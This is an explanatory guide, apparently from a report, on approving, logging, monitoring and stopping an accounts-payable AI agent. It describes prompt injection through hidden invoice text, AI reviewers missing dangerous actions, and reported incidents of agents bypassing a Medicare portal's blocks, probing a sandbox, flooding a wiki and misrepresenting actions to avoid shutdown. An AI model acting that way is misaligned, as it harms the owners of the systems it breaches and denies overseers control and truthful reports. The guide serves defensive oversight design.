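Suppose the supplier usually receives about $8,000 a month and the company sets its limit at $10,000. If it has already received $8,000, the first false invoice brings the total to $9,800 and is paid. The second would bring it to $11,600, so it is held for a clerk, who can see both invoices together. The company loses $1,800 before anyone checks, instead of $9,000. A $2,000 limit would catch the fraud sooner, but would also hold most of this supplier's genuine invoices. The total has to include payments by every copy of the agent. A supplier who adds $50 to each invoice may never reach the limit, so the company still needs to review payments afterwards.

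Data can also leave the company through a series of harmless-looking steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

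### A sound approval, step by step

Suppose the agent asks to pay $3,400 for order 7315. A sound approval could work like this:

1. The payments system holds the request because it exceeds $2,000. The agent can't release it.
2. The system builds the approval screen from the company's own records. The screen shows the amount, the supplier, the bank account and when it last changed, the order, the delivery record, and what the supplier has received this month.
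3. The request goes to a clerk who has the authority to refuse it and the time to check it. If nobody responds, the system doesn't pay.
4. The clerk approves, and the system stores her name with the exact order, amount and account she saw.
5. Just before paying, the system compares the payment with that approval. If the supplier's account has changed or the purchasing team has disputed the order, the approval lapses and the clerk has to look again.
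6. The system makes one payment and marks the approval as used.

The screen shouldn't rely on the agent's summary, because an agent deceived by a false invoice would describe the invoice as genuine. The comparison before payment prevents the agent from getting approval for one action and carrying out another. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which a credential broker carries out only the operation that matches the description the user approved.

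Software can't ensure that the clerk feels free to refuse. If her manager judges her by how quickly she empties the queue, she has a reason to approve everything in it.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the design of the approval screen affects people's decisions. They showed each of 80 volunteers one of four designs and asked them to decide on 12 requests, half of which would break a restriction the user had set.

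| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

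Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Arranging the facts to show their combined effect seemed to help further, but with only 20 people per design the difference could be chance. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. When a violation depended on several linked steps, that screen did no better than the log.

### Approval fatigue

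People who face many requests may start approving them without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates alone don't show that users have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

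Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic used the result to promote an automated alternative. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the fall, since the setting stayed the same throughout the session.

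*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) simulated a day in which an AI agent handled email, travel and purchases. Participants who had to review all 18 of the agent's actions blocked, on average, 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the user's request. They may have allowed some of the others deliberately. Nearly nine in ten let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome.

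These studies differ in how common bad requests were, which is especially relevant to an employer. Bad requests made up half of all requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues and 39% in Yan's, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. A clerk approving payments may see one in a year. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

Too many requests can also lead people to turn approval off:

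- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do.
- Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.
- In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. One said there was "no way" to go through them all.

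Experienced users of Claude Code approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may therefore be watching the agent's work instead of checking each request.

At six a day, the clerk would need more than eight working days to reach 50 approvals. This slower pace should help, but Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The company can test its own clerks by occasionally putting a harmless false invoice in the queue and recording whether they refuse it.

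### A second AI model as the reviewer

An AI model can check requests without getting tired. Claude Code's auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and changes to files inside the user's project without review. A second model reviews everything else. It first makes a quick decision, blocking if in doubt, then reconsiders at length any action it flagged. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software escalates to a person.

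The published miss rates vary enormously:

| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its employees' agents | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Anthropic, the commands shown to the paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| BestHub, deliberately vague tasks | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

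The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a test on jobs such as deleting old files or restarting a service. Another Claude model judged which actions were dangerous, and people checked its judgements. The figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer, because Claude Code's rules had let them through. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that reached it. This test and Anthropic's first two tests used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the reviewer. Even so, vague instructions seem to weaken the reviewer as well as the agent.

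Anthropic's figures also show that reducing false alarms let more dangerous actions through. The quick first decision missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of safe ones. Reconsidering the decision cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. A programmer whose agent takes hundreds of actions a day may prefer fewer false alarms, even with more misses. If the same rates applied to 40 payments a day, the first decision alone would wrongly hold three or four, which a clerk could check in about seven minutes. An accounts department could therefore accept a much stricter reviewer than a programmer would.

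The company also has to decide what to do with flagged actions. In Yan's study, an AI reviewer flagged all seven actions that went too far and three of the 11 that the task required. It passed the flagged actions to people, who approved the overreaching ones 46% of the time. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the task required.

### Whether the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

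Backslash Security, a vendor, agrees that Anthropic's AI reviewer is probably better than a person who clicks "approve" every time, but questions whether to trust one AI model to guard another. Hidden text in an invoice that deceives the agent might also deceive a similar model checking its work.

Anthropic's design partly protects the reviewer from manipulation. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the documents the agent has read or the agent's explanations. Text hidden in a document therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. However, the reviewer may not be able to tell where a detail came from. If the agent asked to pay order 7315, the reviewer wouldn't know whether that number was on the invoice or the agent had made it up.

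Hiding documents doesn't help when both models misread the user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent that overreaches has often misread the user in the same way.

Adding a person may not help as much as expected, because people can miss the same dangerous commands as the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which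 makes sense only if they review more carefully than its testers did.

A reviewer that isn't a language model is less likely to share the agent's weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues built a program that records which files the agent made from which data, and compares each request with the user's restrictions. It caught 89.2% of 120 violations and raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate requests. When its records were incomplete, it caught 63.8% of violations spread over several steps, down from 86.2%. When it couldn't trace a file, it reported the result as unknown. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person.

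### Separating duties

Companies have long prevented fraud by requiring different people to request and approve a payment. The five-country guidance applies this to agents. It recommends giving separate agents separate roles, requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model and read the same false invoice.

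People's duties need separating too. If Maria asks the agent to pay a supplier and then approves the payment herself, she controls both ends of the transaction and the agent adds no protection. The example company could use these rules:

| Payment | Who approves it | Who must not approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $2,000 to a familiar account, within the supplier's cumulative limit | Nobody, if it passes the payments system's checks | Not applicable |
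| Over $2,000 and up to $5,000, or over the cumulative limit | A clerk | Whoever asked the agent to make the payment |
| First payment to a new supplier or account | A clerk, or a manager if it is over $5,000 | Whoever entered the supplier or account in the register |
| Any other payment over $5,000 | A manager | Whoever approved the purchase order |

Because the company has only three clerks, these rules could leave nobody able to approve a payment when two are on holiday. The company should name a deputy in advance, or staff may start sharing logins to get urgent invoices paid.

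## Monitoring what the agent does

Under its approval rules, the accounts-payable agent sends 34 of its 40 daily payments before anyone has looked at them. If one of these is wrong, the company depends on somebody checking its records to find out.

### What a log entry has to contain

An investigator looking into a wrong payment needs to know which program made it, on whose authority, for what purpose and on what information. Running the task again may not help, because the Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that an agent can act differently on prompts that appear identical. The company's systems therefore have to record these facts when the agent acts:

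| Field | What an investigator learns from it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Which program acted | The agent's token |
| Owner | Who answers for the agent | The registry of agents |
| Person acted for | Whose authority the agent used, if anyone's | The agent's token |
| Task | What the agent was supposed to be doing | The system that assigns its work |
| Material read | Which emails and records could have influenced it | The mailbox, order system and supplier register |
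| Tool call | Exactly what the agent requested | The payments system |
| Permission decision | Whether the system allowed the request, and under which rule | The payments system |
| Result | What happened to the money | The payments system |

No single system holds all of this, because the invoice email is recorded in the mailbox and the payment in the payments system. A task number can link the systems' logs if the identity system includes it in the agent's tokens and every other system copies it into its own log entries.

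The field recording what the agent read is the most likely to reveal a poisoned invoice. The entry should identify each email and include a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the email's text. Any change to the text would change the fingerprint, so an investigator can confirm that the archived email is the one the agent read. The NIST concept paper suggests also using such records to help decide what an agent may do next.

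### One payment, logged under two identities

Suppose Maria asks the agent to pay Acme, a regular supplier, on 30 November. The combined log entry might look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T10:04:12Z",
  "agent": "accounts-payable-agent",
  "owner": "head-of-accounts-payable",
  "acting_for": "maria",
  "task": "T-2291: pay Acme's November invoice",
  "material_read": [
    {"email": "88041", "fingerprint": "9f2c41d7"},
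    {"order": "7315"},
    {"supplier": "512"}
  ],
  "tool_call": {"tool": "make_payment", "order": "7315", "amount": 1000},
  "permission": {"decision": "allowed", "rule": "agent, up to $5,000"},
  "result": {"status": "paid", "payment": "P-60177", "account_ending": "4821"}
}
```

An investigator can open email 88041 to look for hidden text, ask Maria whether she requested the payment, and check the account against the supplier register. The entry leaves out the agent's token because a thief who read the log could use it.

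If the agent had used Maria's login, the entry for the same payment would look like this:

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-30T10:04:12Z",
  "agent": null,
  "owner": null,
  "acting_for": null,
  "user": "maria",
  "task": null,
  "material_read": null,
  "tool_call": {"tool": "make_payment", "order": "7315", "amount": 1000},
  "permission": {"decision": "allowed", "rule": "clerk, up to $10,000"},
  "result": {"status": "paid", "payment": "P-60177", "account_ending": "4821"}
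}
```

The second entry is accurate about the money, but an investigator would conclude that Maria made the payment herself. The agent's software may have kept its own record of the task, but the investigator would have to match that record to the entry by time, and could get the match wrong if Maria was also paying invoices that morning.

Misuse is harder to detect when an agent uses an employee's login, because software that looks for unusual behaviour would treat their actions as one person's. A burst of payments at 3 a.m. would be unusual for the employee but normal for an agent that works nights, and the software would have no way to identify which of them made the payments.

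### Why the agent can't keep its own log

An agent that can write to its log can also falsify it. An outsider who hijacked an accounts-payable agent could have it delete the entry for a fraudulent payment. An agent might also delete logs without anyone intending a cover-up, for example because it was told to free up disk space and old logs take up the most room.

An agent that can only add log entries could still leave something out, so the payments system should write the entry for each payment and send it to a separate store that the agent's account can't change. The guidance also advises organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

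The store can make tampering visible by chaining its entries together. If *H* is the function that calculates fingerprints, the fingerprint of entry *n* covers both that entry and the previous fingerprint:

*hₙ* = *H*(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used to calculate the fingerprint of entry 501. An intruder who controlled the whole store could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should regularly save the latest fingerprint outside the store.

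One incident shows the value of automatic records. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the episode, but outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

The company also has to keep its logs longer than misuse is likely to go unnoticed. If it kept them for only 30 days, it couldn't investigate a payment that a supplier questioned after two months. Keeping everything is expensive, because agents' long chains of reasoning produce large and often repetitive logs. The entries above are short enough to keep for years, and the company could delete the full text of each session sooner.

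### What the agent's own explanation is worth

An agent's explanation for a wrong payment may be inaccurate, though it will usually be fluent. A language model composes the explanation after the event from whatever text it still has, and it may have lost the instruction that led to the payment. The OpenClaw assistant lost an instruction this way when its software shortened a long conversation. The five-country guidance also warns that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint.

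The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because that text was part of the model's input when it chose the action. It may still omit some of what influenced the choice. A remark like the OpenAI agent's that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

The payments system's record doesn't depend on the model, so if the agent reports that it paid Acme but the log shows a payment to someone else's account, the company should rely on the log. A mismatch like this can reveal a problem even when the agent's explanations are unreliable. The agencies recommend looking for mismatches between an agent's reports and system logs, and between its stated intentions and its actions.

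System records don't show why an agent acted. They can establish that the agent paid a disputed invoice, but not whether it misread "clear this week's invoices" or knew about the dispute and paid anyway. The agent's reasoning text may be the only evidence of which happened, and the owner should treat any conclusion drawn from it as provisional.

### Rules, past behaviour and the assigned task

The simplest detector is a fixed rule, which raises an alarm when an action meets a condition written in advance. The company could set one rule for any use of the agent's key from an unfamiliar machine and another for any request that a system refuses. Refusals are especially informative because an agent doing its job has little reason to ask for something forbidden. The December access review found three refused attempts to change bank details, some of which could have been 12 weeks old. A rule for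 refusals would have reported each one immediately.

Rules miss whatever their author didn't think of. A detector based on past behaviour can catch some of this by learning what is normal for the agent and reporting large departures. Suppose the agent looks up an average of 42 orders a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 5. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at more than 57 lookups:

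42 + 3 × 5 = 57

If monitoring compares an agent's activity with its past behaviour, a thief who copied order records at the permitted maximum of 100 a day would set off an alarm on the first day. A thief who took two extra records a day would rarely set one off, and could copy 200 in 100 days. The method also produces false alarms at busy times, such as the end of the financial year. It works poorly for a new agent, which has no past behaviour to compare with, and after the supplier changes the model.

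Some departures from normal activity are so large that even simple monitoring would catch them. DSEwiki had received about 20 edits in a decade before OpenAI's agents arrived, so a daily count of edits would have revealed the agents.

A third kind of detector compares the agent's actions with its assigned task. If the task is to pay Acme's November invoice, the agent has no reason to open payroll files, even if its permissions allow it. Ordinary software can check that the payment goes to the supplier named in the task. For less structured work, the company may need a second AI model to judge which actions belong to the task, and that model may misread the task just as the agent did. Vague tasks are also hard to check against. For example, paying a disputed invoice seems to fit "clear this week's invoices".

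This comparison works better over a whole task than one action at a time. OpenAI argues that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours, days or weeks. One of its models spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox before posting its code on a public website. An hour of attempts to get round the same restriction is unusual, even though individual failed connections are common in software work.

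The methods have different strengths against each kind of misuse:

| Problem | Fixed rules | Past behaviour | Assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief using a stolen key or token | Strong if the thief uses another machine | Strong against bulk copying, weak against small thefts | Strong, because the thief's requests usually belong to no task |
| Outsider hijacking the agent through an email | Strong if the hidden text requests something forbidden | Weak against a single ordinary-looking payment | Strong against unrelated actions, weak against a false amount or account |
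| Overreach by the agent | Strong if the agent breaks a limit that somebody wrote as a rule | Moderate, because the agent may overreach in the same way every day | Strong if the task is specific, weak if it is vague |

These ratings are based on how the methods work, not on a measured comparison. They suggest that a company with only a few hours to spend should start with fixed rules for stolen credentials and refused requests, then make the agent's tasks specific enough to check.

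### Misuse that looks like normal work

Suppose a fraudster tricks a clerk into changing Acme's bank details in the supplier register, then sends the agent a false invoice for $1,000. The agent pays it at 11 a.m. from its usual machine, with its own token, for an approved order. The amount is average and the payment matches the task, so it triggers no rule and fits the agent's past behaviour. The only wrong detail in the log entry is the last four digits of the account number, and those match the altered register.

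The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that when an attacker uses a trusted agent's identity, detectors trained on normal behaviour may not flag the misuse until other evidence confirms it.

That evidence has to come from a source the attacker hasn't influenced. Acme knows whether it received the money, so the company could compare its payments with its suppliers' monthly statements. This might take weeks to reveal the fraud, but it doesn't depend on the payment looking suspicious.

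### A hundred false alarms for each true one

A detector that is right about most actions can still be wrong about most of its alarms. The accounts-payable agent takes about five actions per invoice, or 200 a day, so 50 equally busy agents would take 10,000. Suppose that one of those actions is harmful, and that the company's detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it would raise:

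- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 = about 100 false alarms

That is about 105 false alarms for each true one. The chance that any particular alarm is true is the number of true alarms divided by the total:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.0094, or 0.94%

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, checking them all will take one person more than eight hours a day, and about one check in 106 will find something wrong. That person is likely to start dismissing alarms without reading them, much as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

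Catching more of the harmful actions would barely help, because a detector that caught all of them would still raise 100 false alarms for each true one. Reducing the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would cut the ratio to about 10 to 1.

The assumed 1% lies between the false-alarm rates measured for two reviewers of approval requests. In 10,000 actions, the program built by Hossain and colleagues would raise about 417 false alarms. Anthropic's AI reviewer for Claude Code would raise 40, but it missed a larger share of dangerous actions than the other program did. Neither test involved paying invoices, so the figures are only a rough guide.

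Requiring two detectors to agree could help more. If their errors were independent, they would both flag a harmless action only 0.01% of the time, or about once a day, and would still catch 90% of harmful actions. In practice their errors probably overlap. For example, both might flag a legitimate but unusually large invoice from a new supplier.

### Ranking alarms by consequence

The company doesn't have to treat all 101 alarms alike. Suppose that most of the 10,000 actions only read routine records, and that false alarms are equally common for every kind of action:

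| What the action could do | Actions a day | False alarms a day | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money, or disclose confidential data | 200 | 2 | Check at once |
| Change a record that staff can restore | 800 | 8 | Check the same day |
| Read a routine record | 9,000 | 90 | Check one in ten, and any task with several alarms |

Staff would spend about an hour and a half a day checking about 19 false alarms, down from 100. If the harmful action is a payment, the person checking the top row sees about two false alarms for each true one, so they have good reason to take every alarm seriously.

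The ranking should depend on what an action could disclose as well as what it could change. Opening a payroll file only reads data, but it belongs in the top row because the company can't take back a leak. The drawback of ranking is that nine out of ten isolated alarms in the bottom row go unread. A thief who copied one routine record at a time might go unnoticed there, so the company also needs a count of records read over weeks.

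Ranking also lets the company use a more sensitive detector where missing a problem would do the most harm. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the 200 most consequential actions, staff would have ten extra checks a day, compared with 500 if it monitored all 10,000 actions and wrongly flagged the same share.

The guidance suggests that an alarm can trigger a pause as well as a message. For the top row, an automatic pause makes sense overnight, when a payment can usually wait until morning. Pausing for every alarm in the bottom row would interrupt each of the 50 agents almost twice a day, nearly always unnecessarily.

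### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the portal's blocks were a clear no and that the agent found a way around them.

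OpenAI later told the government by email that the agent had made the portal's server carry out instructions sent through its public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

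Almost 100 pages of messages released in parliament show that news of the breach spread slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets them out as a timeline. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026).

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's access until OpenAI found it | 18 June to 11 August | 54 days |
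| OpenAI's discovery until it emailed the government | 11 August to 10 September | 30 days |
| The email's arrival until staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Staff seeing the email until they confirmed the weakness | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

The first two stages make up the 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. (That count uses the US date for the access and the Australian date for the email. On Australian time alone, it is 83 days.)

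Better detection could have shortened only the first stage. OpenAI attributed the second stage to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's email then went to a public address for security tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. A company that sends its agent's alarms to a shared mailbox could see them a day late for the same reason.

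OpenAI already had the evidence during those 54 days, because it later found the access in its own records. A fixed rule could look for an agent that is refused access to a system and then gets in by a different route. The difficulty was volume, since the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A rule that wrongly flagged 0.1% of a billion runs would produce a million false alarms. The problem is much easier for an employer with 50 agents, which has far fewer runs to check.

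The portal's own systems could also have detected the agent, since they had refused its requests, but nobody acted on the refusals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would also examine why its systems had missed the breach. In the invoice example, the employer owns both the agent and the systems it uses, so it can compare their logs. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government could do that alone.

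### What searching the records later costs

OpenAI's wider review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. OpenAI is using AI to search the records for unauthorised access, changes to websites and use of passwords. It has notified more than 100 organisations, sometimes without knowing whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

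OpenAI has since added live monitoring to its tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet unexpectedly. Infobae reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, credited this with letting the company tell the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. But that intrusion also dated from June, so the 48 hours must run from when OpenAI discovered it, which is evidence of faster reporting rather than faster detection.

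Anthropic told the same parliamentary hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Without knowing what share of such cases the search would have caught, nobody can tell whether there were none or the search missed them.

### Measured results are scarce

Developers have begun to use AI models to monitor agents at work. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a second-hand account, describes a system that monitors OpenAI's internal coding agents. Monitoring these agents is sensible because they can reach company systems and inspect safeguards, but an employer can't judge a monitoring system without knowing how many harmful actions it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

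Another signal is a worsening in the user's mood. OpenAI used AI models to find past ChatGPT conversations where this happened, and found that they were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem with the model's conduct. If one conversation in 10,000 had a problem, about two in 10,000 of those with a worsening mood would, which is too few for the signal to work as an alarm. It is still useful for deciding which records to read first. The signal is unavailable when an agent works without a user, such as when it pays invoices overnight.

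An employer can measure its detector's performance by planting test cases. If it has the agent attempt 20 harmless but forbidden-looking actions over a quarter and the detector flags 19, the result is consistent with the assumed 95% detection rate. But the sample is small, and a detector with a true rate of 80% would flag at least 19 about 7% of the time. Staff can count false alarms every day without planting test cases.

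### The privacy cost to staff

A log detailed enough to investigate the agent also contains a lot of information about the people who work with it. All 500 employees in the example can message the accounts-payable agent. Its records would show when Maria started work, how quickly she answered and what she asked for. If she told the agent that a payment was late because she had been in hospital, the log would include that too.

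False alarms further reduce staff privacy. If checking an alarm means opening the messages behind it, 100 false alarms a day could lead someone to read 100 innocent exchanges. Ranking the alarms reduces that to about 19, which protects privacy and saves time.

The company can keep much of the evidence without exposing the messages. The log entry for the Acme payment identifies an email by number and fingerprint without reproducing its text. In most investigations, investigators could start from such entries and open the text only if something looked wrong. The company could require a second person's approval before anyone opens the text, record each opening, and delete the text sooner than the log entries.

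Deleting text early can make an attack harder to investigate. If a supplier reports a missing payment after the company has deleted the invoice email, the company can't recover the email's hidden instruction from the fingerprint. It could keep outsiders' emails, the most likely source of poisoned text, for longer than its employees' messages.

OpenAI's study of worsening moods used only conversations whose users' settings allowed it. Employees have less choice, because they may be unable to do their jobs if they refuse to be logged. Employers should therefore tell staff what the agent records and who can read it, and should not reuse the logs to judge how fast people work. Reusing them that way would give staff a reason to avoid the agent's official account and run an agent under their own logins, where its actions would be logged as theirs.

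## Suspending, removing and recovering from an agent

When an alarm about the accounts-payable agent turns out to be true, somebody has to stop the agent. Disabling its account may only prevent it from logging in again, while work it has already started can carry on.

### What can outlast a disabled account

| What remains | Why it still works | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| A token issued earlier | Many systems check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired | A revocation check, or the token's expiry |
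| An open session on a website | The website checked the login when the session began | Ending the session on that website |
| A queued payment | The payments system has already accepted the request | Cancelling it in the queue |
| Another copy of the agent | It may have its own account or key | Disabling every copy |
| A sub-agent that the agent started | It has its own task and token | Revoking the permissions it received |
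| A schedule or trigger | It can start the agent's software again | Deleting it |

Some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its session, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential also doesn't cancel a request it has already submitted. The service carrying out the request has to cancel it.

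The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents may start sub-agents in ways their operators can't always see. A sub-agent may also work for more than one agent. Suppose the accounts-payable and purchasing agents both use a third agent to look up orders, and the company stops the accounts-payable agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called VERA that would withdraw only the permission that came from the accounts-payable agent, so the third agent could keep working for the purchasing agent. In an emergency the company might prefer to stop the third agent too, because the accounts-payable agent could have passed it a poisoned email.

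An agent without its own account is harder to stop. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 43% said their organisations ran agents on shared or generic service accounts, and 31% said theirs let agents operate under a person's identity. Some organisations did both. Disabling a shared account also stops every other program that uses it, and disabling an employee's login locks them out of their own work, so the person responding to an incident may hesitate to do either.

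### The order of an emergency stop

The person responding should first prevent the harm that is hardest to undo, and leave slow work until the agent can't do any more damage:

1. **Block consequential actions.** The payments system refuses new payments from the agent and holds any in its queue, and the mailbox stops sending its emails. This comes first because the company may be unable to get money or confidential data back. It also works against both a hijacked agent and a thief with a copied token.
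2. **End sessions.** An open session lets whoever controls it act without logging in again, so cancelling the agent's key might not affect it.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This covers the agent's keys, its access and refresh tokens, and any permissions it passed to sub-agents. The agent's software may have logged in again after step 2, so the responder should now check for new sessions.
4. **Cut network access.** This closes routes that nobody thought to list, such as a key the agent found in a file. It comes after revocation because it affects only the agent's own machine, and a thief may be using another.
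5. **Stop the process.** The responder pauses the agent's virtual machine and turns off any software that would restart it. Stopping the process first would have left stolen tokens and queued payments working.
6. **Preserve the evidence.** The responder copies the paused machine's memory and disk, the agent's saved notes, the emails it read and the logs. Copying can take hours, so it comes last, but none of the earlier steps should destroy this material. Deleting the agent in step 5, for example, could erase the reasoning text that might explain what it did.

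The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that its advice includes cutting the agent's connection to the service that runs its model when necessary. Without the model, the agent's software can't decide what to do next.

Software can carry out step 1 automatically when an alarm goes off. If the alarm is false, the company can lift the block, and the only harm is some late payments. The person on call should therefore be able to take this step without waiting for a manager's permission.

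### Five payments in 15 minutes

Suppose the company skips step 1 and only revokes the agent's credentials. The agent's current token has 15 minutes left, and the payments system checks nothing but its signature and expiry time. At 20 payments an hour and $5,000 a payment, the agent could still pay out:

20 × 0.25 × $5,000 = $25,000

The company's other limits may reduce this amount. If the payments system holds every payment over $2,000 for a clerk to review, the five payments could total at most $10,000. On a normal day, the $50,000 rolling cap would also limit the total to about $10,000, because the agent would already have paid out about $40,000 in the previous 24 hours. On a Monday morning after a quiet weekend, the cap would allow all $25,000. The cap might be the only limit on a thief with a copied token, who isn't bound by the agent's pace.

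The payments system can shorten the delay by finding out whether the identity system has revoked the token. There are several ways to do this:

| What the payments system does | Longest delay after revocation | Possible loss | If the identity system goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the signature and expiry | 15 minutes | $25,000 | Payments continue until the token expires |
| Asks the identity system, and reuses each answer for 3 minutes | 3 minutes | $5,000 | Payments continue for up to 3 minutes |
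| Waits for a notice of revocation | Seconds if the notice arrives, 15 minutes if it doesn't | Usually nothing, but up to $25,000 | Payments continue until the token expires, and no notices arrive |
| Asks the identity system before every payment | Almost none | Almost nothing | Payments stop at once |

Revocation notices suit a company with many systems, because the identity system can send the same message to all of them. The OpenID Foundation publishes a standard format for such messages, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. Each receiving system keeps a list of revoked tokens and can drop a token once it would have expired anyway. If a message is lost, the receiving system keeps accepting a token it should refuse. The sender therefore needs to repeat any notice the receiver doesn't acknowledge, and regular test messages can reveal a broken connection.

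Checking the token with the identity system before every payment is the safest method, but it makes payments depend on that system. If the identity system fails, the payments system has to refuse requests it can't check. Otherwise an intruder could keep using a revoked token by knocking the identity system offline.

Checking every payment makes this agent only slightly less reliable. The agent needs a new token every 15 minutes anyway, so a long outage would stop its payments under any of the four methods. With the check, payments stop at most 15 minutes sooner, which delays no more than five payments per outage. The drawbacks are greater for a system that handles thousands of requests a second, because each check adds load and delay. Such a system could check only its most consequential requests.

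### Finding and reversing what the agent did

The company next has to work out when the trouble began, which may be long before the alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off on Wednesday morning, and the log shows that the agent read a poisoned email on Monday morning. Everything the agent has done since then is suspect, including about 80 payments and up to 40 emails, since the permission table lets it send 20 a day. Checking all 120 at five minutes each would take ten hours.

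The list is short because the agent can't change records in any system. If it could edit the supplier register, the company would also have to check the register and every payment staff had made using it since Monday.

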